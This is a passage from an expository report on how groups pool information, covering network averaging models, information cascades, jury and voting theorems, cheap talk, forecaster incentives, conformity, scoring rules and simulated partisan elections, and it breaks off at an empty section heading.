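The plain average is the best estimate only because the signals so far have been equally precise. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, consider people with different error variances, σ_i². If s_i is each person's influence weight, the variance of the final estimate is the sum of s_i²σ_i², which is smallest when each weight is inversely proportional to that person's error variance. Discussion can therefore produce a better estimate than the plain average if it shifts weight towards better-informed people.

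Weight has to shift toward better-informed people by the right amount. Suppose the hub of the ten-person star has a typical error of 20 points and everyone else's is 40. The ideal weight for the hub is 31 per cent, and the star gives it 36 per cent. The final estimate has a typical error of 11.2 points, compared with 12.2 for the plain average. If the hub's typical error is 30, the hub is still the best-informed person, but talk makes the estimate worse, with a typical error of 13.7 instead of 12.4. In this star, talk improves on the plain average only if the hub's typical error is below about 24.5.

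People can also gain influence by being stubborn. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) examines a version of the model in which each person chooses a weight z for their own current estimate and divides the remaining 1 − z among the others in fixed proportions. Each person's influence weight is proportional to 1/(1 − z), so someone who raises z from 0.5 to 0.9 becomes five times as influential relative to everyone else. This helps the group if the stubborn people know the most, but a person can be equally stubborn about a poor signal.

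A more serious problem is that talk can create a bias when well-connected people differ systematically from the rest. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Palermo, Loreto and Cimini, 2026) simulates people who estimate how common an attribute is, such as smoking. Each person starts from their own case and then repeatedly averages their contacts' estimates. In one simulation, 100 people formed two groups of equal size, but members of one group had on average twice as many contacts within their group as members of the other had in theirs. After 30 rounds, the average estimate implied that about 63 per cent of people belonged to the better-connected group. The whole error came from the talk, since the plain average of the starting points was exactly right.

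### When a large network reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson's main theorem concerns networks that grow without limit. They assume independent signals that are centred on the truth, lie within a fixed range and never become arbitrarily precise. The final estimate then approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

For equally precise signals, the proof takes two inequalities. Call the largest weight s_max. Then

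s_max² ≤ s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n² ≤ s_max

The sum of the squared weights is at least s_max², because s_max² is one of its terms. It is at most s_max, because each s_i² is at most s_max × s_i and the weights add up to 1. If s_max shrinks to zero as the group grows, so does the variance of the final estimate. If it does not, the most influential person's error continues to affect the estimate. In the star, for example, the largest weight stays at a third, so the effective number of sources cannot exceed nine.

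A large network can therefore reach the truth even when its weights are far from optimal. DeMarzo and colleagues found that a group of fixed size uses its information optimally only if the weights satisfy a condition Golub and Jackson call "knife-edge". Approaching the truth is much easier. If half the population has three times as much influence as the other half, the effective number of sources falls by only a fifth, which in a large population still leaves enough for an accurate estimate.

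When attention is mutual and equally divided, the theorem implies that the network reaches the truth if and only if the best-connected person's number of connections becomes a negligible fraction of everyone's combined total as the network grows. Someone with 1,000 contacts in a population of a million people with ten contacts each has an influence weight of about 0.01 per cent, which is harmless. The hub of a star network has a weight of about a third, however large the network is.

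Besides popularity, a small prominent group, such as a few pundits, can be an obstacle when people can listen without being heard in return. A group is prominent if everyone else takes at least some fixed share of their opinion from it, directly or through others. Suppose the truth is 0, the pundits start at 1, and everyone else starts at 0 and gives the pundits at least a tenth of their attention. After one round, everyone outside the group is at 0.1 or higher, and only the pundits could lead them back to 0. But if the pundits have enough influence to do that, they also had enough to pull everyone away from 0.

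A person's influence can depend on how much attention they give to others as well as how much they receive. Suppose every follower gives 1 per cent of their attention to a leader and keeps 99 per cent for their own estimate. The leader also keeps 99 per cent and spreads 1 per cent across all the followers. In Golub and Jackson's formula for this case, the leader's influence weight is the share each follower gives to the leader, divided by the sum of that share and the total share the leader gives to the followers. The weight is one half, whether there are ten followers or ten million, because the leader gives all the followers together only as much attention as each follower gives the leader.

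Indirect attention can matter even more. Suppose people stand in a long line, and each gives 90 per cent of their attention to the person in front and 10 per cent to the person behind. The person at the front has nobody ahead, so they give that 90 per cent to their own estimate. Only one other person hears the front person directly, yet the front person ends up with about 89 per cent of the influence over the whole line.

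Golub and Jackson prove that two conditions together rule out all these failures. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention than they give, and any group above a certain small size must give some minimum amount of attention to the rest of society. Neither condition is enough alone, and the line meets only the first.

How quickly people agree doesn't indicate whether they are right. A group agrees at once on the plain average if everyone listens equally to everyone, but it agrees just as quickly on one person's signal if everyone listens only to that person. People agree slowly when they mostly keep to their own estimates or when the network is divided into groups with few links between them. In the model, people divide their attention in the same way on every topic, so their last remaining disagreements also follow the same division on every topic. This helps explain another result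 of DeMarzo and colleagues, in which opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left–right spectrum.

### When few people start informed

The DeGroot model gives everyone a signal at the start, but often most people know nothing about a matter until someone mentions it. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2019) change the rule so that people average only the opinions of contacts who have one. Someone with no opinion adopts the first one they hear.

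An informed person's influence then depends roughly on how much of the network hears from them first. More exactly, it is close to the share of all connections that belong to people nearer to them than to any other informed person. Even a popular person has little influence if their contacts have already heard from someone else.

A network that would otherwise do well can fail when only a few people have signals. Banerjee and colleagues construct one in which nearly everyone is on a large ring, and spokes connect parts of the ring to a small branching tree in the middle. Nobody has more than three contacts, so if everyone had a signal, Golub and Jackson's condition would hold and the group would approach the truth. If only a few people, chosen at random, have signals, nearly all of them will be on the ring. The first opinion to reach a spoke passes through the tree and comes out at every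 other spoke before other opinions have travelled far along the ring, so as the network grows, one person's signal gets almost all the weight.

Other network shapes carry much less risk of a poor estimate. Banerjee and colleagues prove that in networks where everyone's surroundings look broadly alike, even with some random long-distance shortcuts, the variance with k informed people stays within a constant multiple of σ²/k, the variance of the plain average of their signals.

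To see where real networks fall between these extremes, they simulated the process on the advice networks of 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, with about 216 households each. They gave signals to between 2 and 30 randomly chosen households and calculated the effective number of signals in the final opinion. On average, 21.6 per cent of the information was lost, so ten signals were worth about eight. The loss varied between villages, with quartiles of 13 and 33 per cent. The signals were simulated and the updating rule was assumed, so these figures show how the villages' real connections would affect opinions if people followed that rule.

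The average loss rose to 35 per cent when the informed households were clustered together. To see why, suppose again that people stand in a very large ring, and that 20 of them, in two blocks of ten, have signals. Those inside a block have only informed neighbours, so they have nobody new to tell. The four people at the ends of the blocks inform everyone else, so the 20 signals are worth about four. Such clustering seems likely in practice because firms and governments often give new information first to opinion leaders, who tend to know one another.

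### Speaking in turn

Committee members often speak once each, in turn, after hearing those before them. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) study people who do this and naively assume that each earlier statement reflects only the speaker's own signal.

Suppose each speaker hears all the earlier statements and adds them to their own signal. The third speaker hears the first signal from the first speaker and again in the second speaker's statement, so it counts twice. It counts four times for the fourth speaker and 256 times for the tenth. From the second speaker onwards, the first signal makes up half of the evidence behind each statement. For later speakers, the second signal makes up a quarter and the third an eighth. The squares of these shares add up to more than a third, so the effective number of sources stays below three.

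If the members of the committee choosing between two applicants speak in turn and reason naively, the later speakers favour the better applicant about 83 per cent of the time, however large the committee. That is better than the 71 per cent for a member acting alone, but well below the 99 per cent or more for the plain average of 25 members' signals. Naive reasoning distorts confidence even more, because the tenth speaker treats evidence worth less than three signals as if it were worth 512.

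Dasaratha and He prove that naive speakers are sure to reach the truth in the long run only if every person's influence is negligible, and that almost all the usual models of social networks fail to meet this condition. When signals follow a normal distribution, adding links makes a wrong consensus more likely, because people then repeat early signals along more routes. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, the density of links does not affect whether a large network reaches the truth.

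### Seeing choices instead of signals

Bayesians avoid double counting, but they can still lose information when they see others' choices without the reasons behind them. Suppose each committee member in turn announces only which applicant they prefer, and each has a private impression that favours the better applicant 71 per cent of the time.

The first member follows their own impression. The second does too, if we assume that members follow their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if their own impression points the other way, because two impressions outweigh one. The third member's choice therefore reveals nothing about their impression, which leaves the fourth and everyone after in the same position. This is an *information cascade*. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again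 with the third. In general, a cascade begins once one option leads by two informative choices (*Social Learning of Ranking*, 2026).

The chance that the cascade favours the better applicant is 0.71²/(0.71² + 0.29²), or about 86 per cent. The cascade begins after three or four members on average, and adding a hundred more to the committee does not change the result. A secret ballot of 25 members, by contrast, is right 98.7 per cent of the time.

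Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of this kind in 1992. Each follower in these models follows sound reasoning, since joining the cascade makes them more likely to be right, but it also deprives later members of a signal they could have used. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar add that Bayesians never herd on an option that is probably bad given what they have observed, which limits how far such a group can go wrong.

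A wrong cascade can also break if private signals are sometimes strong enough. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) restates a result by Smith and Sørensen for two possible states and a limited set of choices. If there is no limit to how convincing a private signal can be, someone will eventually receive one that outweighs the whole herd. Others will see that person depart from the herd and infer that the signal was very strong, and the group will end up making the right choice. If signal strength is limited, a wrong herd can last forever. With more than two states, the outcome can also depend on what people believed at the start. These results describe the very long run, and a committee of 25 may finish its work long before anyone receives a strong enough signal.

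The shape of the network matters less for Bayesians who act in turn and see only some of those before them than it does in the DeGroot model. Golub and Jackson compare their theorem with one by Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar, in which signals can be arbitrarily strong. In that Bayesian setting, a small group prevents learning only if it is the sole source of information for an unlimited number of others. In the DeGroot model, a small group can prevent learning if everyone gives it a little attention.

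### Voters who copy one another

Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, study majority voting when voters imitate one another. In their model, α fixed voters always support the correct option, β fixed voters always support the incorrect one, and the rest are free to change. At each step, a randomly chosen free voter either keeps their current vote or copies that of a randomly chosen contact, who may be fixed or free. Every voter is a contact of every other.

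The share of free voters who are right keeps fluctuating, even in the long run. Braha and de Aguiar prove that, as the number of free voters grows, the long-run distribution of this share approaches a beta distribution with parameters α and β. A voter who copies a randomly chosen fixed voter is right with probability α/(α + β). If α is greater than β, the majority is right more often than that, but its chance of being right stays below 1 however many free voters there are.

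With two fixed voters on the right side and one on the wrong side, a single voter is right two-thirds of the time, and the majority of a huge electorate is right three-quarters of the time. These figures are the same as for the Pólya urn, which leads to the same beta distribution. With 20 fixed voters on the right side and 10 on the wrong side, a single voter is still right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. As the number of fixed voters grows in the same proportion, the free voters behave increasingly as if they were independent, and Condorcet's original conclusion holds again.

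Braha and de Aguiar say their result shows that social interaction amplifies weak signals, which is true in comparison with a single voter. But if free voters each copied a fixed voter and ignored one another, their votes would be independent, and the majority of a large enough group would almost certainly be right. In the first example, copying one another limits the majority's chance of being right to three-quarters. The proof also covers only populations in which everyone can meet everyone, and they leave sparse or divided networks to future work.

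## Why people may not report what they know

So far, this report has assumed that everyone in the networks reports honestly. Whether real people do depends on what they stand to gain or lose, and they sometimes misreport without wanting to deceive anyone.

### What misreporting does to an average

Each report is the sender's signal plus a distortion, which is zero if the sender passes on the signal unchanged. The average report therefore misses the truth by the average error in the signals plus the average distortion, so the harm from distortions depends on whether they cancel.

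Random distortions cancel out when reports are averaged. Suppose each of 25 committee members has a typical error of 40 points and carelessly shifts their report by typically 30 points, as likely up as down. The typical error of a single report rises from 40 points to 50, and that of the average from 8 to 10. Adding 14 equally careless members would bring the average's typical error back to 8.

Exaggeration in one direction does not cancel out. If a fifth of a committee's members are friends of the applicant and add 30 points each, the average is 6 points too high, whatever the size of the committee. Exaggerations in opposite directions cancel out only if their totals are equal. If half the members add 30 points and the other half subtract 10, the average is still 10 points too high.

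A chair who knows the size of an exaggeration can subtract it. In the committee with the applicant's friends, a chair who knows that a fifth of the members add 30 points can take 6 off the average without knowing which members they are. Subtraction can fail if the scale has a maximum. If everyone adds 15 points but nobody can give more than 100, members with signals of 88 and 97 both report 100, and subtracting 15 gives 85 for each.

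Silence can distort an average even when every report is truthful. Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 70, and five committee members have signals of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If they want the applicant hired and speak only when their signal is at least 70, the three reports average 80. Adding more members who follow the same rule would not remove this bias. In contrast, members who are silent because they are ill only make the sample smaller. A chair who knows the rule can work out that the two silent members had signals below 70, so the middle signal of the five is 70. But this works only if the chair also knows that the silent members had signals to report.

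### Cheap talk

Economists call talk "cheap" when a message costs the sender nothing, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. In this model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose an applicant's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a referee knows it exactly. The committee wants to give a rating equal to the applicant's quality, and the referee wants the rating to be 10 points higher. If the committee believed the referee's numbers, the referee would add 10. If the committee then subtracted 10, the referee would add 20, and so on, so no precise number from the referee can be credible.

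A referee's statement can be credible if it is vague enough. Suppose applicants deserve ratings from 0 to 100, and the referee says only "weak" for anyone below 30 or "strong" for anyone above. The committee then gives the applicant the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If an applicant deserves exactly 30, the referee would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from either possible rating. The referee prefers 15 for a weaker applicant and 65 for a stronger one, and therefore has no reason to lie.

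Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this case in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes on the model: each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the referee's bias. With a bias of 10 points, the scale has room for only two ranges. A bias of 5 points allows three, and with a bias of 25 or more the committee learns nothing. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour) where the committee ignores the referee, so the referee has nothing to gain by giving informative reports.

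The committee's ratings are less precise but not biased, because it knows what this referee means by "strong". With the two-word report, its typical error is about 18 points, compared with 29 without a referee. The referee gains nothing from the bias, since the ratings are no higher on average than they would be under full honesty. Both sides would prefer a more precise report if the referee could make one credible.

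Consulting a second referee sometimes makes reports more honest. Wolitzky describes models in which two senders who both know the truth report it honestly, because the receiver responds to any disagreement with a decision that both of them dislike. This remedy works poorly for a committee whose members make independent errors. They disagree even when they are honest, and averaging depends on their willingness to report different estimates.

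Comparisons can also be more credible than ratings. Wolitzky gives an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller does not care which one the buyer takes, so has no reason to lie about which is better. Making the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two-thirds. By the same reasoning, a referee who wants one of two students to get a job, and does not mind which, could credibly rank them even if the committee ignored the praise for both.

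### Voting against one's own evidence

People may also have reason to misreport when they all want the same outcome. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, point out that most proofs of Condorcet's theorem assume that people vote "sincerely", for the option their own signal favours. They show that this can be irrational even when all voters want to choose the better option.

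People may vote against their own information because a vote matters only when it changes the result, and the circumstances in which it does so are themselves evidence. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1999) gives the example of three jurors who must be unanimous to convict. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, each juror's private signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and each juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above 70 per cent. Suppose one juror's signal points to innocence and the other two jurors vote according to their signals. If either of the others votes to acquit, this juror's vote makes no difference. It matters only if both vote to convict, in which case two of the three signals point to guilt and the probability of guilt is 80 per cent. The juror should therefore vote to convict,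 despite their own signal.

If all three did this every time, their votes would carry no information, so in equilibrium they do it only sometimes. Here, a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict about 8 per cent of the time. An innocent defendant's chance of conviction is then 1.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if everyone voted sincerely. For a jury of twelve that wants to be 90 per cent sure, Feddersen and Pesendorfer calculate that a unanimity rule leads to more convictions of the innocent, and more acquittals of the guilty, than a simple majority. Many participants in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* did vote against their own signals under unanimity.

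Under majority rule, the three jurors have no such incentive. A juror's vote then matters only when the other two disagree, so the juror's own signal is the deciding evidence. Talking before the vote can also solve the problem. If jurors have similar enough standards of doubt, they can reveal their signals to one another, and the voting rule then hardly matters.

Some voters do best to abstain. An earlier paper, *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995), imagines an electorate that believes the status quo is 90 per cent likely to be the better option. At least one voter knows for certain which option is better, but the others do not know how many such voters there are. If all the uninformed voters chose the status quo, one of their votes could change the result only when informed voters had chosen the alternative, which they do only when it is better, so that vote could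 only make the result worse. By abstaining, the uninformed leave the decision to people who know. This has the opposite effect on the result to the committee members' hiding of their low signals. The uninformed voters abstain because they know little, whichever option they lean towards, so their abstention removes noise without adding bias.

*On the Possibility of Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2017) builds on Andrew McLennan's result that, when voters share a goal, some equilibrium leads a large electorate to the right choice if any way of voting would. Strategic voting is therefore not always harmful, and the obstacle may instead be the ballot. In one of the paper's examples, voters want to keep an incumbent only if the incumbent is a moderate, but each voter's signal indicates only whether the incumbent leans left or right. If people with "left"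 signals are more likely to vote for the incumbent, the incumbent does best when furthest left, and if they are less likely to, the incumbent does best when furthest right. No way of voting gives the most support to a moderate, although anyone who could count the signals would recognize a moderate from the even split.

### Forecasters with reputations

Professional forecasters often care more about seeming well informed than about any particular decision. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) examines how this affects their forecasts.

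Suppose forecasters are predicting a figure that has averaged 50 in the past and typically differs from that average by 20 points. Each forecaster also has an independent signal with a typical error of 20 points. A forecaster with a signal of 80 should weight the signal and the past average equally, so an honest forecast is 65.

Honesty alone does not make the average of such forecasts approach the truth, because the past average affects every forecast, much as the shared reference letter affected every committee member's report. If the figure turns out to be 80, the honest forecasts average 65, no matter how many forecasters there are.

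Suppose an employer assumes that forecasts are honest and judges each forecaster by how close their signal was to the outcome. From a forecast of 65, the employer infers a signal of 80. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be about 65, and would rather seem to have had a signal of 65. To give that impression, they would have to forecast 57.5, which is even closer to the past average.

Employers who understand this incentive will not take the forecast at face value. But if they can use any rule to infer the signal from the forecast, the forecaster again has a reason to pretend to have a different signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium fully reveals the signals. In one equilibrium that reveals part of the information, the forecaster says only "above average" or "below average", so the report is vague but not slanted, as with the biased referee.

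A contest that awards the whole prize to the most accurate forecast has the opposite effect. Most forecasts cluster around the past average, so someone who wins with a forecast far from it shares the prize with fewer others. In a large contest, the forecaster with a signal of 80 predicts 68.5. The table compares these strategies with reporting the signal itself.

| How people forecast | Forecast for a signal of 80 | Typical error of one forecast | Typical error of the average of very many |
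|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 65 | 14.1 | 10 |
| To impress an employer who assumes honesty | 57.5 | 15.8 | 15 |
| To win a large contest | 68.5 | 14.5 | 7.6 |
| By reporting the signal alone | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The contest leads forecasters to exaggerate their private signals. This makes individual forecasters slightly less accurate, but it makes the average of a large crowd more accurate because it partly offsets the excessive weight forecasters put on the past average. An incentive to misreport can therefore improve a group's average, although an employer relying on one forecaster would do better with an honest forecast.

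Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest a test to tell these cases apart. The error of an honest forecast should be unrelated to the forecast, while in a contest high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. They cite two studies that found the contest pattern. Forecasters who sincerely overrated their own information would also produce it, so the pattern does not prove that the forecasters in those studies were competing for attention.

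An employer can restore honesty by committing in advance to judge forecasters only by how far their forecasts are from the outcome. This commitment is hard to keep because the employer will later be tempted to work out what the forecaster must have known. The incentive to distort a forecast also depends on how much everyone already knows. In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (*Looking into Crystal Balls*) found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

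### Agreeing with the neighbours

Other people misreport in order to get on with those around them. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, model people who publicly declare which of two candidates is better. Someone who puts a weight α on accuracy gets a payoff from each declaration of

α × (probability that it is true) + (1 − α) × (share of neighbours who agree)

where the probability is the person's own estimate. Suppose a committee member with α = 0.6 is 75 per cent sure that the first applicant is better, but both of the member's neighbours have declared for the second. Declaring for the first applicant is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and declaring for the second is worth 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55, so the member conforms. If the neighbours were split, each declaration would gain 0.2 from agreement, and the member would say what they believed.

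Listeners can learn most from someone who contradicts all their neighbours, since only a person with strong evidence and a high regard for truth would do so. But such declarations are rare. On average, people's declarations are most informative when their neighbours are evenly divided, because the social pressures on them then cancel out.

Everyone in this model hears every declaration, and the network determines only whose approval each person wants, so its shape matters only if people care about conformity. In simulations of up to 20 people, Mohseni and Williams found that a star produced the least accurate beliefs and a circle the most accurate. People are free to be honest when their neighbours are evenly split, but almost everyone in a star has only one neighbour, so this can't happen. This differs from the DeGroot model, where the star did badly because people counted the hub's signal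 repeatedly. In a circle, one dissenter is enough to split the neighbours of the people on either side. When the whole population is evenly split, a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone, does best because everyone's neighbours are also split. Near a consensus, though, nearly everyone in a complete network is under pressure to agree.

Mohseni and Williams also prove that every connected network eventually reaches the truth if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong and some people care almost entirely about accuracy. The result depends on listeners correctly discounting each declaration for the pressure on the speaker. In a simple count of declarations, there is no such discount, so a conformist's declaration is counted as an independent judgment.

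### When sharing is costly

Sharing information takes time and may help a rival. In *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing*, Wang, Civilini and colleagues (2026) model people who guess the mix of coloured balls in a box and earn more for accurate guesses. Each person draws a sample and either shares it with all their neighbours, giving up some earnings for each neighbour, or keeps it private and still benefits from what others share. People occasionally copy a neighbour's strategy, more often when it is successful.

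Wang and colleagues compared all 21 connected networks of five people. If everyone shares, the complete network gives the most accurate individual guesses. With two equally common colours and one draw each, its expected squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.17 in a ring, 0.20 in a line and 0.50 if nobody shares. But the complete network also has the lowest rate of sharing, because sharers give something up for each of their four neighbours, while non-sharers can learn from just as many neighbours without doing so. The line has the highest rate. When people choose whether to share, the ring has the lowest error overall, because it does fairly well on both accuracy and sharing.

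That ranking depends on the size of the rewards and on how strongly success affects whom people copy. If it has no effect, the complete network is best again. For very large random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, Wang and colleagues derive the best number, k:

k = √(Rs/(Dc) + 1) − 1

Here R is the reward for accuracy, s is the number of draws each person makes, c is the cost of sharing with one neighbour, and D measures how varied the colours are (0.5 for two equally common colours). With one draw and a cost of 1, the best number of neighbours is four when the reward is 12 and ten when it is 60. They also found that, at certain rewards, it helps to give more draws to people with few connections, because sharing costs are highest for well-connected people with a lot of information.

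These results concern the accuracy of individuals. Withholding information from neighbours need not make the group average less accurate. If the five people share nothing with each other but each submits an honest guess to an organiser, the average of their guesses uses all five samples and has an expected squared error of 0.10, the same as if everyone had shared in the complete network. The group average becomes less accurate when people also withhold or distort what they tell the organiser.

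### Paying for honesty

An organiser can try to encourage honesty by paying people according to a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. For a forecast of a yes-or-no event, one such rule pays 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely expects to earn 0.79 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Simpler formulas can reward exaggeration. If the payment is just the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, the same person expects to earn 0.58 by being honest and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

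A scoring rule is only one of the sender's incentives. Suppose a referee loses k times the squared error of a rating, but gains g for every point added to it. The referee does best by exaggerating by g/(2k) points, so doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration but never removes it. Scoring rules also require an outcome to score against, as *Collective Revelation* points out. A committee, for example, never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

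*Peer prediction* replaces the missing outcome with another person's report. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and each member gets a "good" impression of 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones. A member with a good impression should put the chance that a colleague has one too at 68 per cent, and a member with a bad impression should put it at 32 per cent. The organiser converts each member's report into the matching forecast of the colleague's report, then pays the member for that forecast using the proper scoring rule. If the colleague reports honestly, the member expects to earn the most by also reporting honestly, with an expected payment of 0.78.

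But if both members always say "good", each earns 0.90, so they have a reason to collude. The organiser must also know the probabilities in advance. More fundamentally, the scheme rewards members for predicting each other's reports, whether or not their own are true. Two members who have read the same overgenerous letter can earn more by repeating it than by reporting what they learned in their separate interviews.

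*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) presents a method that does not require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In the hiring example, a member with a good impression expects 68 per cent of a large group to share it. The member also expects colleagues with bad impressions to predict only 32 per cent, so the average prediction should be about 56 per cent. Because the member expects "good" to be more common than the group predicts, the member can expect a higher score for giving that answer. The same reasoning applies to people who think they are in a minority, so they have no incentive to side with the majority.

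This argument assumes that the group is large, that its members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and that the others answer honestly. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, for example by developing versions for small groups. Even when the method works perfectly, the honest opinions it yields may share a bias.

Asking people to predict others' answers can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. Suppose people give an average probability of 65 per cent that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but predict that others will average 75 per cent. "No" is more popular than expected, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. This works here because people who know the answer also know that many others will get it wrong. If everyone had been misled in the same way, nobody would expect others to disagree, and the predictions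 would not reveal the mistake.

### Decoding a known slant

Listeners who understand a sender's motives may be able to infer what the sender knows even when the report isn't honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that rational readers can infer forecasters' signals from their contest forecasts. In the example above, anyone who knows the past average and the forecaster's rule can tell that a forecast of 68.5 came from a signal of 80. Readers can't recover the exact signal from a report of "above average", because many different signals lead to those words.

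A known slant can make some messages more informative. Suppose a newspaper endorses candidate A 90 per cent of the time when A is better and 60 per cent of the time when B is. If the two candidates are equally likely to be better, an endorsement of A raises the probability that A is better only to 60 per cent. An endorsement of B, which goes against the newspaper's slant, raises the probability that B is better to 80 per cent. Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *News We Like to Share*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that sophisticated voters can learn from partisan media, provided they know each item's source and how slanted that source is.

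Silence can also be informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which people can withhold information but not lie from those in which they can lie freely. When people cannot lie, hiding information may fail because others can infer it from their silence. Suppose applicants can show a committee their test scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If only those who scored above 50 showed them, the committee would assume that the rest averaged 25, so someone who scored 49 would gain by showing their score. The same reasoning applies at each lower cutoff, until only the lowest scorers have nothing to gain.

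The argument fails if some people have no information to share. Suppose 80 per cent of candidate A's supporters receive a news item that points to the better candidate 70 per cent of the time, and they share it only if it favours A. A supporter is then silent 44 per cent of the time if A is better and 76 per cent of the time if B is, so one supporter's silence makes B about 63 per cent likely to be better. To work this out, a listener must know how often supporters receive news, how accurate it is, and how selectively they share it. Participants in Pogorelskiy and Shum's experiments shared selectively, yet as listeners they largely took what others shared at face value.

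Working out the original rating is even harder when partisans repeat one another's claims. If each person adds 10 points when repeating a rating, a listener must know how many people have repeated it, as well as how much each one adds. If three people have repeated it, subtracting only 10 points leaves the rating 20 points too high.

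## Simulations of voters who talk to one another

In an election, honest mistakes and deliberate exaggeration spread together through the same network. Researchers study this mix with *agent-based models*, simulations in which each person follows set rules.

### An election with 1,000 voters

Lee and Hsiao simulated 1,000 voters choosing between candidates A and B. In the baseline, a third support A, a third support B and a third are independents. The program adds voters to the network one at a time and tends to link each newcomer to voters who already have many links. Voters end up with an average of six contacts each, and a few become hubs.

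Each candidate has a quality between 20 and 80 that all voters value equally. Partisans also gain a personal bonus of 1 to 10 points (5.5 on average) if their side wins, and lose the same amount if it doesn't. Every voter starts with one to four signals about each candidate and averages them. Each signal has a typical error of 40 points.

In each round, all voters rate both candidates to all their contacts. Independents report their estimates honestly. Partisans add their bonus to their own candidate's rating and subtract it from the rival's. A voter whose current estimate is x then moves to

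(x + δ × sum of trusted reports)/(1 + δ × sum of trust weights)

where δ is 0.1 and each report is multiplied by the listener's trust in the speaker.

| Listener | Trust in A's supporters | Trust in B's supporters | Trust in independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supporter of B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After 500 rounds everyone votes. A vote is correct if the voter would have cast it knowing both candidates' true qualities.

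In the main example, A's quality is 77.9 and B's is 46.4, the same figures used earlier for the two job applicants. Independents start at about 80 per cent correct, as expected from one to four signals this noisy, and rise to nearly 90 per cent. B's supporters also improve for about 20 rounds, but then fall to about 20 per cent correct and stay there, rating B at roughly 90 and A at roughly 40.

Independents do no better than 90 per cent, even though hundreds of honest people are pooling their signals. This is partly because they listen only to one another. If a third of the voters in a network like this are independents, placed at random, about 18 per cent of them have no other independent among their contacts, so they never revise their first estimate.

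These percentages measure individual accuracy. Although the talk badly misleads B's supporters, the election still turns out well because the winner doesn't change. If nearly all of A's supporters vote for A, A wins with about 70 per cent of the vote. The two parties also err in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancel in the electorate's average estimate.

### Why the exaggeration grows

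Lee and Hsiao argue that the error grows because the partisans' biases add up. If n partisans each add a bias, they write, the total bias is the sum of all n, "which grows with network size rather than canceling out".

The voters average the reports they hear, so a shared bias stays the same size however many people share it, even though the sum of their biases grows. If partisans started out 5.5 points too high and reported honestly from then on, their estimates would settle 5.5 points too high.

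The error grows because partisans add the bonus again in every round. Take a cluster of partisans who all rate their candidate at x, have k trusted co-partisans each and hear nobody else they trust. With an average bonus of β, each of them hears reports averaging x + β and moves to

(x + δk(x + β))/(1 + δk) = x + βδk/(1 + δk)

In the next round they inflate this new estimate, and so on, which makes the rating climb by the same amount each round indefinitely. The formula does not include the size of the population, and the climb cannot exceed β per round even with unlimited contacts.

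A run in the paper's appendix can be used to check the formula. It has no independents and the voters are split between two parties, so an average voter has three contacts in their own party. The formula then gives a drift of (0.3/1.3) × 5.5, or about 1.27 points per round. Lee and Hsiao report that by round 500 A's supporters rated A at nearly 500 and B's supporters rated A at nearly −300. Both groups started from about 78, so their ratings drifted roughly 0.8 points per round in opposite directions.

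In the run, the error keeps growing as predicted, but at a little under two-thirds of the predicted speed. Unequal numbers of contacts don't explain the shortfall, because in a connected cluster the formula still holds with k as the average number of contacts. The paper describes the divergence as accelerating, but the published rules imply a steady rate. The two camps' errors still largely offset each other, since the midpoint between 500 and −300 is 100, only 22 points above A's true quality.

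### How independents limit the damage

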